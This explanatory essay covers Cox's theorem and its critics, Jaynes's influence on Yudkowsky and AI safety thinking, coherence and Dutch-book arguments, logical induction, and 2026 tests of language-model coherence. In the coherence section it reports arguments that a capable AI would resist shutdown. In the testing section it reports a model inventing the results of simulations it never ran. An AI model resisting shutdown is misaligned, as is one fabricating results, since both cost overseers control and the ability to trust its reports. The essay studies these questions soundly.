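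Each row below gives one value of F, because F must map the entries in the third and fourth columns to the entry in the fifth. The weights differ greatly in scale between groups, but this doesn't affect the ratios within a group.

| Group | Weights | First point, given the first two | First two, given all three | First point, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
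| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − d)/19 |

Now combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in both ways:

- F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − d)/19
- F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

The results differ. They would have to agree if some rescaling turned F into multiplication, so no rescaling turns these plausibilities into probabilities. Yet Halpern shows that F can be infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing for inputs above 0, with S(x) = 1 − x.

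Cox's argument shows that the two groupings agree when the three values form a chain, meaning that they are the plausibilities of some C, of B given C, and of A given B and C. In Halpern's example, 3/5 occurs with 5/11, and 5/11 with 11/19, but no chain contains all three. A finite set of propositions has only finitely many chains, and the equation can fail for all other values.

The failure also bears on updating, because Halpern's plausibilities satisfy all three probability rules on any fixed information and fail only in how they relate one body of information to another. If all three points of group 4 are possible, the conditional probability of the first point given the first two is (3 − d)/5. Someone who follows Halpern's function and then learns that the true point is one of the first two moves to 3/5 instead, so she doesn't conditionalize, even though her plausibilities are coherent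 at every stage.

### Repairs and their price

The gap is particularly awkward for Jaynes because he insisted on starting from finite sets of propositions. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, state that his proof is incorrect as written.

The mathematician Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 by adding a density condition: for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there must be a chain of propositions whose plausibilities come arbitrarily close to them. The grouping equation then holds at closely packed points, and continuity extends it to the rest. The condition requires infinitely many propositions, so Paris's theorem doesn't apply to two dice, which have only 36 outcomes.

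Adding an endless series of fair coin tosses to a finite problem supplies the missing values. The robot must then assign plausibilities to tosses that aren't part of the original problem, and combine those tosses with the original propositions by the same rules.

Halpern's most promising suggestion is to use one scale for all problems. A plausibility of 1/2 would mean the same in weather forecasting as in medicine, and F and S would be the same everywhere. The chain that is missing from one problem could then occur in another, so each problem could be finite. This fits Jaynes's conception of a general logic, and Van Horn defends it by comparison with deduction, arguing that mathematics would hardly have advanced if every new subject had needed new rules of logic. He also points out that even a single finite problem can call for infinitely many plausibilities. If a robot knows only that a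 point lies on the edge of a right triangle, the plausibility that the point is on the vertical side should rise smoothly as that side gets longer. But this repair rules out a robot with only, say, seven grades of belief, and Halpern sees no obvious reason why such a robot could not be reasonable.

Terenin and Draper replace density with a requirement that the theory still work when one imagines the same event repeated. They also assume a form of continuity. Their version covers the dice.

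Paul Snow replied to Halpern that Cox had seen the problem. In 1946 Cox explicitly assumed that the grouping equation holds for all values. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern withdrew his claim that Cox had overlooked this, calling the claim a "glaring inaccuracy". He kept the counterexample, though, and argued that the explicit assumption makes the theorem less persuasive. Any sufficiently smooth F that satisfies the equation everywhere is already multiplication on another scale, whether or not it has anything to do with belief. Cox also needs the equation for S to hold for all values, including those that never occur as plausibilities, and Halpern could find no natural reason to require that. He thought there were many other justifications for using probability, and did not conclude that people should give it up.

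### A theorem without real numbers

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, starts again with four conditions, each modeled on a feature of ordinary deductive logic:

1. Logically equivalent propositions are equally plausible, and logically equivalent information makes no difference.
2. Defining a new symbol as shorthand does not change the plausibility of anything that doesn't mention it.
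3. Adding irrelevant information, which shares no symbols with the question or the existing information, changes nothing.
4. If A implies B on the given information but B does not imply A, then B is strictly more plausible than A.

He does not assume that plausibilities are real numbers, that any two are comparable, or that they are densely packed, and his argument uses no function F. The first two conditions let him translate any question into a standard form, in which exactly one of n cases is true and A holds in m of them. Adding an irrelevant choice among k alternatives multiplies both m and n by k, so by the third condition only the fraction m/n matters. By the fourth, a larger fraction means strictly greater plausibility. Plausibilities are therefore equivalent to fractions, and the probability rules follow by counting.

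Van Horn's theorem avoids Halpern's objection, but it still assumes a single plausibility function for all problems, with an unlimited supply of symbols. It also proves much more than Cox's theorem, which does not determine the probabilities, because it gives equal weight to every case that the information allows. A robot that knows nothing about the machine must give each of the four cells in the table a probability of 1/4, as the operator's second colleague did. To reach the operator's own figures, the robot would need further premises, such as that the machine is in one of ten states: three faulty with the light on, one faulty with it off, two sound with it on and four sound with it off.

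The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected equal weights because they prevent learning. Even after a hundred black ravens, the next is still as likely as not to be black. Van Horn answers that the example omits an assumption people take for granted, that ravens share some unknown tendency to be black. Once the premises include this assumption, the hundred ravens are evidence about the next one. The reply works when background knowledge can be stated as propositions, and Van Horn leaves open whether it always can.

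### Single numbers and classical logic

Glenn Shafer, who developed a rival theory based on "belief functions", objects to measuring belief by one number. He argues that a person's belief in a proposition does not settle how much she doubts it, and that someone with no evidence may have no belief either way. His example is whether there is life around the star Sirius. If ignorance means spreading probability evenly, "life" and "no life" get 1/2 each. But if the possibilities are "life", "planets without life" and "no planets", life gets only 1/3.

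Van Horn replies in his 2003 guide that the two lists express different information, since the longer one includes the knowledge that life needs planets. This removes the contradiction, but an ignorant person's answer still depends on how she lists the possibilities. Shafer's completely ignorant person treats "there are planets" and "there is life" alike, with no belief in either and no doubt of either. Under the fourth condition of Van Horn's later theorem, planets must be strictly more plausible, because life implies planets and not the reverse. People who find that obvious have a reason to reject Shafer's account of ignorance, and the reason doesn't presuppose that plausibilities are real numbers.

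The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects that Cox's derivation assumes every proposition is either true or false, an assumption it uses when it cancels two negations. Some logicians reject this assumption, and it looks doubtful for vague statements such as "Jim is tall". Jaynes accepted the limit. His robot could consider whether Beethoven and Berlioz ever met, but not whether Beethoven's music had a better sustained quality than Berlioz's. Van Horn suggests having the robot reason about "Mary said that Jim is tall", which is definitely true or false. The robot can then use vague testimony as evidence, though it still can't judge whether Jim is tall. Neither Cox's theorem nor Van Horn's gives someone who rejects classical logic a reason to use probability.

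### Choosing the prior

Cox's rules do not determine which prior Jaynes's robot should start with. In his preface, Jaynes called the principles for assigning probabilities from incomplete information "fully half of probability theory" as needed in applications.

His simplest principle is indifference, which he derived from the consistency requirement. If the robot knows only that exactly one of n possibilities is true, and swapping their names would leave its information unchanged, it must give each a probability of 1/n.

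Often the robot's information favors some possibilities over others without settling their probabilities. In such cases, Jaynes has the robot choose the assignment with the greatest entropy among those that fit its information, so that it assumes nothing the information does not support. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p log p, which is largest when they are all equal. If the robot knows only that the expected score of a die is 4.5, rather than the 3.5 of a fair die, the probabilities it assigns rise from about 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six.

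Suppose the robot knows only that the machine has a fault with probability 0.4 and that the light comes on with probability 0.5. The operator's table fits these figures and has an entropy of 1.28, using natural logarithms. The table with the maximum entropy, 1.37, has 0.2 in each faulty cell and 0.3 in each sound one. In that table, the light is no evidence of a fault. The robot gets the operator's table only if it also knows that the light comes on for three out of four faults.

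Maximum entropy is a further principle that doesn't follow from Cox's theorem. An expected score constrains the robot's probabilities, while Cox's rules only cover conditioning on propositions. The result also depends on which possibilities the robot distinguishes, as in the Sirius example. For continuous quantities, Jaynes proposed finding changes to a problem, such as a change of units, that don't affect what the robot knows, and requiring the prior to stay the same under them. Van Horn's guide notes that several priors meet this requirement if there are too few such changes, and none do if there are too many.

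Jaynes also disagreed with de Finetti about infinite sets, such as the lottery with infinitely many numbers. He held that an infinite set has no probabilities until someone specifies how to reach it as a limit of finite sets. For example, the probability that a whole number is even can be anything between 0 and 1, depending on the order in which one counts the numbers.

### The book among scientists

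*Probability Theory* grew out of lectures that Jaynes first gave at Stanford in 1956, then repeated and extended at universities and research laboratories until 1970. The book has ten chapters on principles and elementary applications and twelve on advanced ones. Its examples include telepathy, the discovery of Neptune, jury decisions and the weather in Central Park. In several chapters, Jaynes attacks the standard statistical methods of the day.

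Scientists were reading and arguing about Jaynes's book well before 2003. Halpern cites a 1996 draft in the paper that presents his counterexample. By then Cox's theorem already had a following in artificial intelligence, where the researcher Peter Cheeseman had called it the "strongest argument" for standard probability theory in 1988. The theorem had less effect among statisticians, and Terenin and Draper wrote in 2015 that it was still not widely known. Some critics object to more than the proof. Velupillai, for example, calls Jaynes's remarks on the foundations of mathematics misguided. Costa, a neuroscience and psychology researcher at Turin, finds in the book an answer to Hume's problem of induction, the problem of what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. On his reading, people need only keep their beliefs consistent with their information. That answer still depends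 on the prior, as Carnap's raven example shows.

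## Jaynes's influence on rationalists and AI safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, brought Jaynes's ideas to the rationalist community, people who try to improve their own reasoning and who gathered around the blog Overcoming Bias and later the forum LessWrong. In 2000, Yudkowsky had co-founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted to learn how to build "Friendly AI", meaning safe and beneficial AI.

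### What Yudkowsky took from Jaynes

Yudkowsky was using Bayes' theorem before he took up Jaynes's view of it. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) he recalls a puzzle in which a mathematician says she has two children and at least one is a boy, and you have to find the probability that both are boys. If she was asked "Is at least one a boy?", the answer is 1/3, because her "yes" rules out only two girls. If she volunteered the remark, and a mother of one boy and one girl would have been equally likely to mention the girl, the answer is 1/2. Someone told him that orthodox statisticians say 1/3 in both cases, since nobody can know how likely she was to choose that remark. Yudkowsky replied that leaving out the probability of her remark amounts to assuming that it is 1.

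Before reading Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, Yudkowsky thought of Bayes' theorem as one useful tool among many. The book convinced him that it was a law. Jaynes would solve a problem in several ways, get the same answer each time, and then find the faulty step in other people's conflicting answers. Yudkowsky came to see probability theory as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox". In his view, someone who had to approximate the rules because the exact calculation was too long would still do worse than the ideal.

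Yudkowsky also adopted Jaynes's view that a probability describes a state of knowledge. Jaynes (1990) used the name "Mind Projection Fallacy" for the mistake of treating the products of one's own imagination as real properties of nature. In *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky applies the term to looking for probabilities in the environment. The machine in the earlier examples is either faulty or sound, and the probability of 0.4 describes the operator's information about it. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, still credits Jaynes with the term on its *Mind projection fallacy* page.

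In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Yudkowsky explains that for Jaynes there was only one correct prior for a given state of partial information, so people could not choose their probabilities freely. Cox's theorem alone doesn't establish this objective Bayesian position.

Yudkowsky then applied Jaynes's standard to AI. He had noticed that people, himself included, were proposing designs for Friendly AI because they couldn't see why those designs would fail. He resolved to use only designs he understood well enough to see that nothing else would work. He threw out his earlier theories and began studying how to extend probability and decision theory to a system that can reason about itself and change itself. In *The Level Above Mine*, he writes that he hoped to master AI as thoroughly as Jaynes had mastered probability, but admits he had not done so.

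Some readers objected at once in the comments on *My Bayesian Enlightenment*. Larry D'Anna called the book's first two chapters "absolutely, wretchedly awful" and wrote that he knew of no version of Cox's theorem that came close to supporting Yudkowsky's description. Halpern's counterexample supports him, at least for finite problems, because its plausibilities break the rules of probability without producing any paradox. Another reader pointed out that someone might starve while calculating the most nutritious thing to eat. A third answered that engineers don't build ideal heat engines either, but that understanding the ideal helps them design a locomotive. This reply defends using an ideal as a guide but doesn't show that the Bayesian ideal is the right one.

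### Paradoxes and infinite bets

Yudkowsky's confidence in the rules rested partly on Jaynes's chapter about paradoxes. In *Trust in Bayes* (2008) he retells one of them. If you pick a cell at random from a grid 5 cells wide and 7 tall, the probability that its column number is smaller than its row number is 20/35, or 4/7. If the grid is infinite in both directions, every row contains only finitely many cells where the column number is smaller, so the probability seems to be 0. But every column contains only finitely many cells where it isn't, so the probability also seems to be 1.

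Jaynes's solution, as with the even numbers, is to treat the infinite grid as a limit of finite ones. The probability approaches 1/2 if the grid stays square as it grows, and 3/4 if it stays twice as tall as it is wide. Yudkowsky concluded that when Bayesian reasoning seems to produce a contradiction, people should look for an illegal step, as they would in a proof that 1 = 2.

A harder case in the same post is a Dutch book by the philosopher Vann McGee. He imagines tossing a coin until it lands tails and offering an endless series of bets, with stakes measured in utility. The first bet loses 1 if tails first comes up on toss 1 and wins 3 if it first comes up on toss 2, so its expected value is −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25. The second loses 4 if tails first comes up on toss 2 and wins 9 if it first comes up on toss 3, for an expected value of 0.125. Every later bet is favorable too, but someone who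 takes them all loses a total of 1, whichever toss first lands tails. McGee concluded that a rational person's utilities must have an upper limit.

Yudkowsky refused to accept a limit. He argued that a person can take any finite number of the bets without having to take them all, because the value of the infinite package isn't the limit of the values of the finite ones. Neel Krishnaswami, who had sent him McGee's paper, objected that this gave up the principle of choosing by expected utility. The objection has some force, because the usual Dutch book argument assumes that someone who should accept each of several bets should accept them all, and Yudkowsky's reply abandons that assumption for infinite sets of bets. His reply doesn't affect the argument for finite sets.

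### How many people read the book

Nobody seems to have measured how many LessWrong members have read *Probability Theory*. One member, who had read as far as chapter 4, guessed in a discussion on the site that fewer than 5% had read a substantial part of it, reasoning that reading groups for the book usually failed and people rarely quoted it. A search of the site found 718 hits for "Jaynes", compared with 128 for the statistician Andrew Gelman and 127 for Ronald Fisher. These counts are weak evidence of readership, since people can mention Jaynes without having read him.

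The LessWrong page *ET Jaynes* lists 21 posts. The highest-scoring one shown, with 64 points, reviews only the first six chapters of Jaynes's book, and the two reviewers admitted they did not fully follow the derivation of the product rule. Most members probably learned about Jaynes from Yudkowsky's posts, not from the book.

Members knew about Halpern's objection, but it attracted little attention. A question about his paper scored 13 points and drew 7 comments, and another, about whether Van Horn had fixed the theorem, scored 9 and drew one comment. One member pointed out that a large supply of random bits would largely remove the problem, much as an endless series of coin tosses does. Another wrote that Halpern had solved the difficulty in a second paper. This overstates the case for Cox's theorem, because Halpern kept his counterexample in that paper.

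### Chapman and Ngo

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, disputes the claim that probability theory extends logic. Cox's theorem covers propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Predicate logic also has "all" and "some", so it can express relations between things, as in "every machine has a part that some technician can replace". In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, on his website Meaningness, Chapman argues that "logic" normally means predicate logic, and that people knew long before Cox that probability extends propositional logic. Scientists often combine probability with predicate logic without trouble, but doing so in general is an open research problem. Chapman thinks the confusion probably began with Jaynes.

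Van Horn, who had defended Cox's theorem against Halpern, conceded the main point, writing that Jaynes was not versed in mathematical logic and had failed to identify which logic he was extending. In Van Horn's view, people use predicate logic to build a model of a situation and probability to reason about which possibilities in the model are true. Brian Blais conceded less, reporting in *Probability Does Extend Logic* that he could not find any logical conclusion outside the reach of probability and that most of Chapman's complaints seemed to be about notation.

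Blais is right about finite cases. With ten machines, "all the machines are faulty" is a long "and" statement. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed how to handle infinite cases too, by assigning probabilities to statements of predicate logic. The probability of an "all" statement is the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer "and" statements. But a coherent reasoner must give credence 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every statement that the axioms refute, and no computer program can do this for all statements. Chapman's criticism therefore matters little for ordinary uses of probability, but it counts more against the idea that Jaynes had found the complete rules for a reasoning machine.

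Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, raised a different objection in "Why I'm not a Bayesian" (2024). Like Colyvan, he doubts that every proposition is simply true or false. Ngo argues that most of what people say is vague or approximate, so it is true to some degree. He also thinks that people reason mainly with models, which can be partly right, rather than with separate propositions. For example, Newton's mechanics is strictly false, so a Bayesian who asks only whether it is true must give it a credence near 0, yet engineers rely on it every day.

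A Bayesian can reply by asking a more precise question, such as whether Newton's equations will predict a satellite's position to within a meter. That proposition is true or false, and a Bayesian can assign it a high credence. The reply works well when people know which predictions they need, but Ngo's objection is strongest for a broad model that they will use for purposes they haven't yet thought of.

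Other critics accept Bayesian methods but deny that they are a law. The essay *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* disputes Yudkowsky's idea that good reasoning must have a hidden Bayesian structure. It argues that the non-Bayesian parts of a successful method are usually harmless and sometimes helpful. A defender can answer that anyone who departs from the rules is open to a Dutch book. In AI safety, that answer became the basis for predictions about how advanced AI would behave.

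### Would a powerful AI have to be coherent?

Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2017 in "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities". One of his examples is a person with circular preferences among three pizzas. If she will pay a penny for each swap to a pizza she prefers, she can end up with the pizza she started with and three pennies fewer. Inconsistent probabilities lead to similar losses. Yudkowsky argues that if an agent never makes choices that are certain to leave it worse off than it could have been, it will behave *as if* it had probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility.

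He concluded from this that people should expect a very capable AI to look like a maximizer of expected utility even if nobody designed it as one, because developers, or the AI itself, will tend to remove wasteful behavior. This matters for safety because many arguments that an AI would resist shutdown assume that it maximizes expected utility.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in "There are no coherence theorems" (2023) that the theorems people cite do not show this. The best-known ones, such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but not that an agent who breaks an axiom will suffer a sure loss.

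Thornley concentrates on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent comparing two options either to prefer one or to be exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no settled preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, leaving it worse off than before. But it can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Its preferences are still incomplete, so no utility function represents them, but nobody can exploit it.

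The same is true of betting prices. An operator might buy a $1 ticket on "faulty" for 30 cents or less and sell one for 50 cents or more, but refuse to trade in between. She has no fair price and no single credence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates the statistician Peter Walley's result that ranges of prices avoid a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of credences fits inside them. If her range for "not faulty" is 50 to 70 cents, credences of 0.4 in "faulty" and 0.6 in "not faulty" fit, so no bookie can make a Dutch book against her.

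John Wentworth and David Lorell answered Thornley in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023). They compare an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee whose members can veto changes. The members could often all expect to do better by agreeing in advance to let some changes through, and such agreements would fill the gaps. So the gaps might not last, but that depends on what agents would choose or what training would produce, which the theorems don't settle. Thornley has proposed using the gaps for safety, by training an AI to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later.

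### Logical induction

The demand for coherence also brings back the problem of logical omniscience, the need to be certain of every theorem. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, working with MIRI, addressed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) by weakening the demand. In their model, a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement each day, while a separate process slowly lists proved theorems. Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it needs to choose its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

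A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Gains and losses count as possible if the theorems proved so far do not rule them out. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit. It may still lose some money to any of these traders, and its prices on a given day may be incoherent.

This weaker condition still requires the reasoner to learn a lot. Suppose endlessly many true statements follow a pattern that a fast program can recognize, but each proof takes years. If the reasoner kept pricing them at 50 cents, a trader could keep buying tickets and make 50 cents on each one when its proof arrived. To prevent this, the prices must approach $1 before the proofs appear. When no fast program can find a pattern, as seems true of very distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is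 a 7" must settle near 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor exists, by describing a program for one. The program works through a list of all the efficient traders and gives each a limited budget. Every day it combines their orders into those of a single trader and looks for prices at which that trader can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist if the traders' orders change smoothly as prices change. The program is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees concern the long run.

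Logical induction keeps the idea behind the Dutch book but gives up conditionalization as a general account of how opinions should change. A logical inductor's prices can change after another day of calculation without any new observation, so it is a better model of Einstein's discovery about Mercury's orbit than conditionalization is.

### Tests of AI systems

In 2026 several research groups measured how coherent existing AI systems are, mostly by looking at the probabilities the systems report or the predictions they make. They weren't testing Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns the choices of much more capable agents.

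Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 language models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in a separate session for each event, for the probabilities of 14 events the next day. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all released before the newest systems of late 2026. They then calculated the largest profit that a bookie could guarantee by betting at those probabilities.

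In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add to only 0.7833. A bookie who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes about 0.011 whatever happens, for a total stake of 1.

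The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, or from 20 cents to about $20 on stakes of $100. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. This fits the idea that better reasoners are more coherent but does not show that capability produces coherence. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, was released in August 2025 and is generally less capable than several of the models it beat.

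GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence also depended heavily on the prompt. It almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events at once. It rose sharply when they added a note from a user whose gut feeling was a probability of around 70%.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B for three kinds of incoherence. When the models answered in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book in almost every combination of model and test. When they answered within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

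Dragonevskiy offers a possible explanation for inconsistency between chats. Suppose half the people who wrote a model's training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly might then give the claim a probability of 0.8 when a question resembles the first group's writing and 0.2 when it resembles the second's. A bookie could buy a ticket on the claim from the model at 20 cents, sell it back at 80 and keep 60 cents. More training of the same kind would make the predictions more accurate, so it would not remove the inconsistency. If this is right, optimizing a model to imitate people who disagree can leave it open to a Dutch book.

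Filbry and colleagues also tested updating. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments, given the prior and all the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' theorem. Without step-by-step reasoning, five open models ended up giving the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian program did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came very close to the exact answers, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In a harder version that needed simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made up the results of simulations it had not run, but it matched the exact program once it could run code. These results show that the models can apply Bayes' theorem when given the problem in the right form, but not that they update this way without that help.

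*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies statistical models and neural networks, not chatbots. It calls a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. An operator whose credence is 0.4 fails this test if she plans to stay at 0.4 when the light comes on and move to 0.2 when it doesn't, because her expected future credence is 0.3. The test is weaker than conditionalization, since she would pass by staying at 0.4 whether or not the light came on.

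Incoherence affected decisions made using the models. Reason and colleagues used the models to choose which data to collect next, estimating the value of new data with two formulas that always agree when a model is coherent. For eight approximate models on simulated problems, the formulas disagreed on between 26% and 80% of decisions. In a simpler experiment, using one model with the first formula produced worse data than choosing at random, but using it with the second did almost as well as exact Bayesian updating. However, the harm from a disagreement depended mainly on how accurate the model was, and did not correlate with how incoherent it was.
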